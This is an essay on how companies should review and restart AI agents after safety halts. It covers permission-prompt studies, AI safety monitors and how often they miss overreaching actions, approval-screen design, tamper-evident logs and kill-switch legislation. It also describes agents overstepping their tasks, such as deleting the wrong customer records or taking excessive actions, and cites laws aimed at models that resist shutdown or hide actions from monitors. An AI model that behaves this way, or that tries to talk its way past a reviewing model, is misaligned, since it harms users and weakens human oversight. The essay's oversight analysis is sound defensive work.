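To test whether people notice a bad request, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

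Anthropic ran this study on its own product and used it to justify asking people less often. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not damage anything of theirs, so developers protecting their own code would probably do better. But the testers' refusal rate was only 5%, so developers could do much better and still not be reliable reviewers.

Fatigue is one likely reason for the approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* argues that repeated approval may reflect habit or delivery pressure rather than growing trust. Poor prompts are another likely reason. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without review, and in 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt did not explain what the command would do to the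 files. For example, a prompt to run an installation script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

Asking for confirmation less often did not reduce approval of excessive actions in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which were excessive because they went beyond the task. One group reviewed every action and approved 40.3% of the excessive ones. For another group, a model handled eight actions automatically and passed on ten, including all seven excessive ones, of which participants approved 46.1%. A third group set its own rules in advance, mostly chose to have the assistant ask each time, and approved 66.8% of the excessive actions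 it was asked about.

One of the seven was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most people would not mind. Excluding that call, the first two groups still approved 32% and 40%. The money and accounts were imaginary, and Yan tested everyday tasks rather than restarts. Still, participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so a company cannot tell whether its reviewers are effective by asking them.

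The prompts in the second group described each action but did not explain why the model had passed it on. An operator who sees only "approval needed" after a safety halt similarly lacks an explanation of why the system stopped.

### Letting the user overrule an alarm

When OpenAI's July 2026 monitor pauses a session, the user reviews what happened and may let the agent continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged the actions they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less.

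The pause gives the user time to look, and OpenAI made the agent's actions easier to inspect. But the user who decides whether the alarm was false also wants the task finished. The Alton Towers engineers were in a similar position. OpenAI gives no figures for how often users continue a paused session, or how often they are right to. For a minor alert this is probably good enough, since the user knows the task best. For an alert about customer data or other people's systems, somebody with no deadline should decide.

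Claude Code brings in a person only after its automatic check has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic describes this as a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user would not want. When Claude Code runs without a user interface, there is nobody to ask, so the harness ends the process. This refusal by default seems right.

When a user is present, Claude Code falls back to asking them to approve each action, the kind of review that went badly in Anthropic's planted test. A user who sees that the agent has hit its limit may pay more attention than usual, but Anthropic reports no test of this. Showing all the blocked actions together would help, because three attempts to reach the same forbidden file look much more worrying in a list than one at a time.

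### Whether an informed person judges better

The case for human confirmation assumes that an informed person judges better than the halted system. Anthropic's planted test is weak evidence against this assumption, because most of its testers saw a command only in passing, with no diagnosis and no sign that anything was wrong. But the test does show that a person can approve something without making an informed judgement.

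The assumption is strongest when the person knows something the system does not. For example, the employee who read the 180 disputed customer records knew that a mother and daughter can share a surname and an address.

Expertise and a stake in the result also seem to help. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) looked at studies of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Nine studies found the bias and four did not. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks they knew nothing about and had no stake in. When experts did work that matched their real jobs, the evidence for the bias was much weaker or absent. The studies were few and quite different, so expertise may not fully explain the results.

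The effort needed to refuse also affects whether a confirmation counts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants in which people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra work. If operators can resume an agent with one click but must fill in a two-page form to refuse, some will resume it to avoid the form.

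The assumption fails when the person has only the system's own account to go on, as at Hamilton, is mistaken about the same thing as the system, or has no time to check.

Another model can check some things much better than a person. In Anthropic's test, which planted obviously dangerous commands among many harmless ones, the automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. People blocked only six that it had let through, which would have raised the total to 943, or 89.6%.

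The check did worse when it had to work out what the user wanted. Anthropic also tested it on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, and it missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. A user who asked an agent to "clean up" can tell better than any model whether that included deleting shared files.

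A program or a second model can check all 6,580 pairs against the new rule, but a person should judge the rule itself. For example, whether two records with the same name and date of birth but different email addresses should be merged into one customer depends on how the company uses its records.

A second model's verdict can also mislead the person who reads it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people making judgments with help from an AI that is usually but not always right, and found that it was difficult to give them useful assistance. One precaution is to have the operator record a view before seeing the model's. Another is to keep the halted agent's arguments from the reviewing model. Anthropic's check receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, partly so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve something. The check did worse on the test of excessive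 actions when Anthropic also included the agent's own text and the results of its tools.

### Designs that help

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the content of an approval screen matters. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless unless the reviewer knows where the data came from. Eighty volunteers made 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe actions, using one of four screens.

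| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original limits and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last screen's adjusted advantage over the log was 7.9 percentage points, but this is uncertain, since the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with the last screen and 7 of 30 with the log.

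Suppose these rates carried over to restarts and 27% of halted runs were faulty, as in the earlier illustration. Out of 100 halted runs, reviewers with the short description would restart about 15 faulty ones and needlessly refuse 6 sound ones. Using the last screen would reduce the faulty restarts to about 7 but raise the needless refusals to 10. That is a good tradeoff for an agent that deletes customer records, and the extra 17 seconds hardly matter after a halt that has already lasted hours.

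The same study supports binding an approval to an exact action. Adding the exact details to the approval screen cut unsafe approvals by nearly 12 points, although this figure is also rough because only 20 people saw each screen. Hossain and colleagues recommend taking those details from a trusted record rather than from the agent's description, and checking again if they change after the review. For the database, the harness can store a hash of the approved list of deletions. If the agent adds a record to the list, the hash no longer matches and the approval lapses.

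The operator can also be asked to state the cause. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists a documented reason for agreement, as well as for disagreement, among the known remedies for automation bias. To write "it matched relatives; it now also compares first name and date of birth", an operator must have understood the diagnosis, or at least found it. People can paste in a stock sentence, so the company should read some of the reasons. I think this is worth requiring after a safety halt, but requiring it for every routine command would be hopeless.

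A second reviewer makes sense where a mistake would be serious or hard to undo. If each of two reviewers approved 24% of unsafe restarts and their mistakes were independent, both would approve about 6%. But their mistakes will rarely be independent if they read the same wrong diagnosis, or if the second reviewer sees that a respected colleague has already approved the restart. The second reviewer should therefore get the evidence without the first reviewer's decision. After the Smiler crash, Alton Towers required a senior member of staff to authorise and carry out any manual override, according to Attractions Management, a trade magazine. This puts a named person in charge, but there is no data on how well it works.

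Planted test cases show whether reviewers are still paying attention. The company prepares a restart request with a known mistake, such as a plan that still deletes relatives, and makes sure that approving it has no effect. A few tests are not enough, because a reviewer who catches ten out of ten could still have a true miss rate of about 26% (0.74¹⁰ is roughly 5%). The company therefore has to pool results across reviewers or over many months. Anthropic's study shows that planted cases can measure inattention, but it does not show that they fix it.

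Weber and Taneja (2026), in *Making Agents More Consistent*, also propose recording how long reviewers take over each decision, how often they refuse, and whether they open the evidence. If approvals take seconds, nobody opens the evidence and no request is refused for a quarter, their system stops admitting new automated procedures without supervision. They have not tested whether this improves decisions. A low refusal rate may also be correct if the requests are good, so it is better treated as a reason to run planted tests than as proof of carelessness.

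### Two screens for the customer-records agent

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in production show a raw command on a single line. A restart screen built the same way might look like the middle column below.

| Part of the screen | Bad screen | Good screen |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | "Agent paused by monitor." | "The agent deleted 3,000 records. 180 were wrong and have been restored." |
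| Cause | "Issue resolved." | "It treated relatives at one address as duplicates. The new rule also compares first name and date of birth." |
| Evidence | None | Links to the database log, the 180 records and the trial of the new rule on the copy |
| Still unknown | Nothing shown | "Customers may have changed their details since the trial." |
| What resuming permits | "Continue task?" | "Delete the first 500 records on the approved list of 6,580. No email. No other changes." |
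| Expiry | None | "Ends after 500 deletions or at 17:00 today, whichever comes first." |
| Operator's reason | Not requested | An empty box: "What caused the halt, and why will it not recur?" |
| Choices | "Yes" and "Yes, don't ask again", with "Yes" already selected | "Keep halted" and "Permit these 500 deletions", with "Keep halted" already selected |
| If nobody answers | Resumes after ten minutes | Stays in safe mode |

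An operator could approve the bad screen without learning that the agent had deleted anything. The good screen shows facts from the database log and the diagnosis, lists what nobody has checked, and leaves out the agent's opinion that it is ready to continue. An operator who is worried about recent changes can keep the agent halted and ask for a new trial on a fresh copy, which takes about an hour and needs no special justification.

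## The record of a restart and what the law asks for

Once the operator has permitted the first 500 deletions, the customer-records agent can resume work. If it halts again that evening, the colleague on duty may not know about the relatives whose records it deleted in the first run. A restart record describes the halt, the diagnosis and the confirmation so that the colleague can take over. It also lets the company find out later who allowed the restart and why, and notice when the same kind of halt keeps happening.

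### A pump restarted without its safety valve

On 6 July 1988, an explosion and fires on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry concluded in 1990 that the disaster most probably began with the restart of a pump.

The platform had two pumps for condensate, a flammable liquid that separates from natural gas. Workers had shut one down for maintenance and, as a separate job, had removed its pressure safety valve. They covered the opening with a metal plate that was not leak-tight. That evening the other pump stopped, and the night shift began bringing the first one back into service, unaware that its valve was missing. Condensate leaked at the plate and exploded.

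The platform used written permits for such work, and the removal of the valve had its own permit, but that information did not reach the people who restarted the pump. Cullen blamed failures in the permit system and poor communication at the shift handover.

The first pump had stopped for planned maintenance rather than a safety halt, but a company could lose track of a halted agent in the same way. Suppose another team has switched off the monitor for an update and noted this in its own maintenance log. The evening operator could read everything about the customer-records halt and still restart the agent without a monitor. The restart screen should therefore show open work on the monitor, the backup and the database, as well as the agent's record. The harness can also block the restart while any of these safeguards is out of service.

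### What to write down

| Field | Entry for the customer-records agent |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The monitor halted the run because some deleted records might not have been duplicates |
| State at the halt | 3,000 records deleted, 40 deletions queued, 6,960 planned, one email sent |
| Evidence examined | The database and mail logs, the query that selected the records, and the backup from before the deletions |
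| Cause | Found: the agent matched people by surname and postcode. Not found: why the monitor reacted so late |
| Repair | 40 deletions cancelled, 180 records restored, first name and date of birth added to the rule |
| Confirmed by, and grounds | The operator, by name: "The trial on the copy kept all 180 relatives" |
| Scope | The first 500 deletions on the approved list of 6,580, with no email and no other changes |
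| Expiry | After 500 deletions or at 17:00, whichever comes first |
| Outcome | Blank until somebody has checked the 500 deletions |

The form must accept "not found" as a cause. If it doesn't, people will enter their best guess, and the next reader will take it for a finding. At Hamilton, the technician couldn't find the Therac-25's fault, and that should have been a reason for caution. In the customer-records case, if the operator sees that nobody knows why the monitor was late, they have a good reason to permit only 500 deletions.

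The harness can enforce the expiry with a short-lived credential. If the agent's access to the database expires at 17:00, the deletions stop then, even if everyone has forgotten the record.

IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks who has the authority to stop an agent built into business software, the vendor or the customer's chief information officer. A restart raises the same question. A vendor that clears a halt for all its customers is vouching for its product, but it has not looked at a particular customer's 3,000 deletions, so the record should name someone at that customer who has looked at them.

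Several records together can reveal a fault that each operator missed. Suppose an agent has run 20 times this year and halted four times, and each time the operator recorded a false halt. If the monitor halts 5% of sound runs, as in the earlier illustration, and the halts are independent, 20 sound runs would produce four or more halts only about 1.6% of the time. The agent may have a real fault, or the monitor may regularly halt it for something harmless, so the company should reopen the four cases. The count doesn't prove a fault, though, because a company with 300 such agents should expect about five of them to reach four halts by chance.

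### Making changes to the log visible

A record is poor evidence if the agent, or an embarrassed employee, can quietly rewrite it. A hash chain makes such changes visible:

1. The harness writes the first entry and calculates its hash.
2. It places that hash in front of the second entry and calculates a new hash from the two together.
3. It does the same for every later entry, so that hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ), where eₙ is the new entry, hₙ₋₁ is the previous hash and H is the hash function.
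4. To check the log, a program recalculates the hashes from the beginning and compares them with the stored ones.

Suppose the second entry reads "180 of 3,000 deletions were wrong" and somebody changes 180 to 18. The entry's hash changes and no longer matches the one stored with the third entry, so the checking program reports where the chain broke.

Metere builds the log in enclawed this way and adds three precautions. The software puts each entry's fields in a fixed order before hashing, so that the same content always gives the same hash. It also adds simultaneous entries one at a time, because two entries could otherwise follow the same predecessor and make an intact log look as though somebody had tampered with it. Finally, it strips out control characters such as line breaks, because an attacker could otherwise use a line break to make part of an entry look like a separate one.

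When the operator connects this log to enclawed's controls, the log records every pause, resumption and approval decision. The stop command takes a reason, but the resume command does not. A company using enclawed could therefore prove that a session resumed at 14:10 but have no record of why, unless it added the reason itself.

The chain alone offers little protection against somebody who can write to the whole log. That person can change an entry and recalculate every later hash, since the method is public. They can also delete the last ten entries, and the shorter chain will still be valid. The company therefore has to keep the log on a system that accepts new entries from the harness but does not let the harness or the agent alter old ones. It can also copy the latest hash to a separate system every hour, which would expose any later change to the entries it covers. Metere leaves write-once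 storage to the organisation that installs enclawed. Enclawed passes Metere's own tests, which include attempts to shorten and reorder the log, but these tests do not measure how well a particular company has protected its storage.

Customers' details should not go in the chain, because deleting a name from an old entry at a customer's request would break every check from that point on. The entry can hold a record number instead, with the name in an ordinary file that the company can delete.

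Even a perfect chain cannot prove that an entry was true when somebody wrote it, that the harness logged everything that happened, or that the reviewer read anything. If the operator writes "I checked all 180 records" without opening one, the chain preserves that sentence as securely as an honest one. Planted restart requests are a better test than any log of whether the reviewer reads the records.

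### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies its logging and oversight duties mainly to high-risk systems. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as machines.

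| Article | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to log events automatically | Whether anyone records the decision to restart |
| 14 | The people overseeing the system must be able to stop it, and it must halt in a safe state | Who may start it again |
| 19 | The provider must keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months | Whether the grounds for a restart are kept with them |
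| 26 | The organisation using the system must assign competent people with authority to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use if the system may present a risk | When the suspension may end |

So the Act requires a stop and a log but sets no procedure for restarting. An organisation that suspended a hiring system on Monday could restart it on Tuesday without breaching any of these four articles, provided it had informed the provider and the authorities and no longer had reason to think the system presented a risk. It would not have to record why it no longer saw a risk. Article 12 comes closest to requiring a reviewer's name, because logs for remote biometric identification must identify the people who verified the results.

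If a repair amounts to a substantial modification, Article 43 also requires a new assessment of whether the system complies with the Act. For most of the listed uses, the provider does this assessment itself. The assessment concerns the changed product, so it would not determine what to do with queued actions or which saved state to use.

Six months is also a short time for spotting recurring halts. Even if the Act covered the customer-records agent, a company that cleans its database once a year could lawfully have deleted last year's logs before the same fault returned. Storing the short restart records for several years would cost little, even if the company discards the bulky logs.

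### American bills on stopping AI

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is a U.S. House bill by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Under the sponsor's text of 13 July, the Department of Homeland Security would require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. A company would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it.

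After an incident, the department could order the company to use these powers. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and telemetry, notify operators and users, and confirm that it had complied. The department would verify this by audit, inspection or similar means. Breaking these emergency rules could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

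The text contains no provision on restarting. It sets no end date for an order, requires no diagnosis before the system returns, and gives no test for lifting the order. A company may ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If the department doesn't decide within five days, the request counts as refused. The company may also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

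Reconsideration within 48 hours suits a company that thinks the order was a mistake. A company that accepts the order and needs three weeks to find and repair the fault would have no stated way to show that it had done so. The department could presumably lift its own order, but neither side would know in advance what evidence would be enough. By contrast, after Salem the NRC told nuclear operators what they had to understand before a restart.

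The bill's duty to preserve evidence would help a later diagnosis, but it best covers the model's weights, which are easy to preserve because they do not change when the model halts. The contexts, memories and queues of the halted sessions are easier to lose, and it is unclear whether a company would have to keep them because the bill does not define "telemetry".

Businesses that use the model would learn of the shutdown order, but the bill does not require anyone to tell them when it ends. Their harnesses would handle the shutdown as an outage, so thousands of agents could resume as soon as the model came back, without anybody checking what they had been doing. A vendor could prevent this by keeping its customers' agents halted when it restores the model, until each customer confirms that its own can restart.

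When writing the rules, the department would have to consider milder measures than a shutdown, including slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving an operation to a backup system or an earlier version. An earlier version could keep an essential service running while people investigate, but only if it does not have the same fault.

The shutdown power in the bill's text of 13 July is broader than the one described in Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, which is for deployed models that cause catastrophic harm. One kind of incident requires at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, but a model that interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction, or hides its actions from a monitor, would qualify without causing any damage. Incidents during structured testing would not count, so Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu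 Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether the bill would cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face, which began in an internal test of an unreleased model.

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill on 23 July. On 26 November it was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it between the November elections and the start of the new Congress in January.

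Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to have a kill switch. The company, not the government, would decide when to use it. On 16 September Kennedy asked to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that one senator can block, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Stopping such software could indeed harm patients, which is a reason to plan a fallback and a restart along with the switch. In the remarks Anews reports, Kennedy explained who would press the switch but not how a system would return to service.

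The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). It would also provide for licensed independent organisations to assess how companies respond to the risks they detect. WLRN's summary includes no rule on restarting, but such an assessor could reasonably ask to see restart records.

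However, the FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in areas including audits and incident reporting. That might prevent a state from requiring restart records on its own. Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, released an outline on 19 November that would allow more protective state laws, but Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no bill text had followed.

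## Keeping recovery usable when a person must confirm

The case for human confirmation depends on delay doing less harm than a repeated fault. This is easy to accept for the customer-records agent, but a company with hundreds of agents may have more halts than its staff can review, and some systems cause harm while they are stopped. San Francisco had both problems on one evening in December 2025.

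### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo designs its driverless taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may first request confirmation from a remote worker, a precaution the company introduced in its early days. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the late answers added to the congestion.

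The cars coped well at first, but the requests piled up towards evening, according to testimony reported by The Voice of San Francisco. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that about 70 remote workers are on duty at any time for Waymo's fleet. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) puts the fleet at more than 2,500 cars, or about 36 for each worker on duty. That staffing is probably plenty on an ordinary day, when few cars need help at once.

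People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. The city's dispatchers called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Waymo suspended its service at 6 p.m. and resumed it a day later. Before the suspension, the mayor had texted Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

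Waymo told the state regulator that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three instances are few compared with 7,000 crossings, but a 40-minute delay to an ambulance could be fatal.

These were not safety halts, since nobody suspected the cars of misconduct. CBS News also reports that cars lost their mobile connection, so the backlog may not explain all 63 cases. But a company that reviews halted agents can build up a similar backlog, and how long a system can wait for an answer depends on where it stops, since a car can wait an hour at the kerb but not in the middle of a junction.

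### How long a halted agent waits

Suppose a company has one reviewer on duty day and night, and a review takes s = 10 minutes on average. If λ is the number of halts a day, the reviewer is busy for a share of the time

ρ = λs / 1,440,

because a day has 1,440 minutes. If halts arrive independently at random, and most reviews are short but a few are long, the average wait before a review begins is

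W = sρ / (1 − ρ).

This is the standard formula for a queue with one server, called M/M/1. With 100 halts a day, ρ is 0.694 and the average wait is about 23 minutes. The last column of the table uses the matching formula for two reviewers sharing a queue.

| Halts a day | Share of time one reviewer is busy | Average wait, one reviewer | Average wait, two reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35% | 5 minutes | under 1 minute |
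| 100 | 69% | 23 minutes | 1 minute |
| 130 | 90% | 93 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 140 | 97% | 350 minutes | 3 minutes |

Going from 100 to 130 halts a day adds 30% to the work but quadruples the wait, because a reviewer who is busy 90% of the time has little spare time to catch up after several halts arrive together. At 144 halts a day or more, the queue grows without limit. One person can review only 48 cases in an eight-hour shift, so "one reviewer" here means a post that several people fill in shifts.

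The formula also assumes that halts are independent, but the requests for help in San Francisco were not. If a faulty update halts 100 agents at once, five reviewers need 200 minutes to clear them, and the average agent waits 95 minutes for its review to start. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within hours, but many computers could no longer start properly and receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand, one at a time. Although the cause was known by then, recovery took days in many places because each technician had so many machines to repair.

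Whether the wait is worth it depends on how many faulty restarts the review prevents. In the earlier illustration, 27% of halted runs were faulty, and volunteers using the best approval screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment approved 24% of unsafe actions. If both figures applied, reviewing 100 halts would take 1,000 minutes and stop about 20 of the 27 faulty restarts. Preventing each faulty restart would take about 49 minutes of a reviewer's time and keep five agents idle for about half an hour each.

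Requiring a person to confirm the restart is worthwhile for the customer-records agent, because another run of wrong deletions could take an employee a day to sort out. An agent that drafts replies for a person to read before sending may as well restart on its own, because a poor draft wastes only a minute or two of the reader's time.

### Recovery times in space

Operators of spacecraft accept far longer delays. In 2018, Travis Imken of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and his colleagues collected records of 240 safe-mode events from 21 interplanetary spacecraft. Pujari, Imken and Lightsey fitted curves to these data in *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft* (2019). The average recovery took about 56 hours, and between 71.5% and 74.5% of recoveries ended within 72 hours. In the curve that fitted best, about 5% of recoveries formed a separate group that took roughly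 nine days, so an operator who planned only for the average would be unprepared for them.

Pujari and colleagues include in a spacecraft's outage the wait for the next scheduled radio contact, the time spent deciding what to do, the repair and the time a command takes to reach the craft. In their simulation of a Mars orbiter, ground controllers made contact every three days, so a halt could go unnoticed for almost that long. They suggest more frequent contact, and spacecraft that send more informative data about their own condition. A company can do the same for AI agents, without reducing the time for judgement, by alerting a reviewer at once and having a program gather the logs before the reviewer arrives.

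The return to work can have its own time limit. Aerospace Corporation's *Space-Cyber Requirements for Future Systems* includes a requirement that a spacecraft return to operations within 20 minutes from "cyber-safe mode", a minimal mode for surviving an attack. The limit applies once operators have dealt with the threat, so they need not rush the diagnosis. A company could promise that an agent will be working within 20 minutes after someone confirms its restart, without promising when that person will decide.

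How much a delay matters depends on what the craft was about to do. When Cassini went into safe mode after more than six years at Saturn, engineers did not expect full operations to resume before its next flyby of Titan. But 53 more flybys were planned, according to NASA JPL's *Engineers Assessing Cassini Spacecraft*, so the mission could tolerate missing one. The Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter spent eight days in safe mode in February 2018 after it detected a low battery voltage, and its team then spent more days cautiously restoring full service, according to NASA JPL (2018).

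Spacecraft with electric engines can tolerate less delay, because the engines produce so little thrust that they must run for weeks or months at a time, and safe mode switches them off. *Statistical Analysis of the Role of Invariant Manifolds on Robust Trajectories* (2024) warns that missed thrust can cause the whole mission to fail if designers have not allowed for it. This precaution matters because a spacecraft has a 60% chance of entering safe mode within 200 days, according to Gereshes' *Missed Thrust Events in Deep Space Trajectories* (2019), which uses Imken's data.

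Companies can plan for halts in the same way. A halt of a few hours means people go unpaid if an agent prepares the payroll the night before payday, but it does almost no harm if the agent starts two days earlier.

### The case for automatic restart

Software engineers have good reasons to let programs restart without human confirmation. *Crash-Only Software* (Candea and Fox, 2003) argues that an internet service should have only one way to stop, by crashing, and only one way to start, by recovering. It cites studies that trace much of the downtime in large systems to transient bugs, which come and go with conditions such as timing and load. A restart often clears these bugs. Because the recovery code runs at every start, engineers can also find its mistakes during normal operation instead of in an emergency.

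Fast recovery also means that false alarms cause little downtime. In Candea and Fox's prototype, restarting one component took less than a second, so a supervising program could restart any component that merely looked faulty. Waiting to be sure might cause more downtime than restarting a healthy component by mistake. When faults occurred, the prototype completed 78% more requests than a version that could not restart its parts this way. Requiring human confirmation in such a system would lengthen a one-second interruption to 23 minutes, usually with no benefit.

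The argument is even stronger when losing a service does harm, because a rule that makes a machine wait for a person can hurt someone if no person is available. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that Waymo's cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, and that less human intervention would make them safer.

This is a convincing case for crashes and outages, and for many requests for help. Candea and Fox limit it to services that handle many short tasks, most of which must be safe to repeat. Their design does not deal with data errors or with Byzantine failures, in which a component keeps running but can produce wrong results. The customer-records agent failed in this way, running smoothly and answering promptly while it deleted the wrong people's records. Restarting it would have cleared a memory leak or a lost connection,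 but the agent would still have treated relatives as duplicates, and it might have sent its email again.

Candea and Fox point to established remedies for wrong results, such as running three copies of a component and comparing their answers. This works when the copies fail independently, as three pieces of hardware often do. But three copies of one language model, given the same vague instruction, could easily agree to delete the records of the same mother and daughter.

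A stopped system may also need to move to reach safety, and this seems the best use of automatic action after a safety halt. A driverless taxi could pull over to the kerb by itself, then wait for a person to confirm that it may carry passengers again. This practice would need an exception for a car that has just hit something, because a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian while pulling over.

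### Fewer cases for each reviewer

A company can sort halts by severity so reviewers can focus on the dangerous ones. Suppose 70 of its 100 daily halts come from agents that only write drafts, and it lets those agents restart automatically. The reviewer then has 30 cases a day, and the average wait falls from 23 minutes to under 3. But a dangerous halt sorted into the wrong category gets no review, as happened with a dangerous fault on the Therac-25. The sorting should therefore depend on what an agent's credentials allow it to do, which the harness has on record.

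Handling the most severe cases first is not always the right order either, because a less severe case may be holding up others. Some of Waymo's stalled cars were blocking others, and Stanford CIS, a technology law centre, points out that clearing the street could mean freeing particular cars first. Similarly, an unimportant halted agent may have locked a file that 20 other agents need.

When many halts have the same cause, one confirmation can cover them all. After the power cut, Waymo made a similar change that lets it alert its whole fleet to a regional outage, so cars no longer need to request confirmation at each dark signal, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). If one bad update halts 100 agents, one reviewer could spend an hour diagnosing the problem and then release them all, instead of five reviewers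 spending 200 minutes each.

The danger is that one wrong diagnosis restarts 100 agents, or that a few of them halted for a different reason. The Smiler engineers made this kind of mistake when they blamed a new stop on an old fault. Checking a sample is poor protection, because if five of the 100 halts have a different cause, a random sample of ten will miss all five about 58% of the time. It is better for a program to compare every agent's log with the supposed cause and send each mismatch to a reviewer individually.

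A person can also approve restart conditions in advance. For an agent that copies files, the rule might be: "If the disk was full, and at least 20% of it is now free, and no file was partly written, restart once." A small program outside the agent tests the conditions, and the record names the person who approved the rule. Advance approval removes the wait, but the person approves a type of event without seeing the event. The conditions might all hold even if something else has gone wrong. It makes sense to limit each rule to one restart, so that a second halt goes to a person, and to give the rule an expiry date. Candea and Fox set a maximum number of retries for a similar reason, since repeated requests can overload a component that is still recovering.

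Advance approval covers only the situations somebody anticipated, so an instruction about dark traffic lights is no use in a flood. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service in the city again on 18 November 2026, after several cars caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets.

### More reviewers, or a cheaper wait

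Adding a second reviewer is the simplest remedy. With 130 halts a day, it cuts the average wait from 93 minutes to 3, but leaves each reviewer idle more than half the time. This idle time keeps the queue short, though it may look like waste to a manager. Reviewers can do other work between cases if they can drop it at once.

Extra staff help much less when all the systems halt at once. Clearing 100 halts within half an hour would take 34 reviewers, and few companies will keep that many trained people on call for a rare event. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Cyprus Mail that the government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. That seems justified for cars, since a halted car can block an ambulance. For office agents, a shared confirmation and a few people on call are usually enough.

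San Francisco's dispatchers were left on hold even though they knew exactly which cars were in the way. If a company's agents can affect outsiders, it should give those outsiders a separate line for reporting harm, staffed by someone who can order an agent moved or shut down without first working through the backlog.

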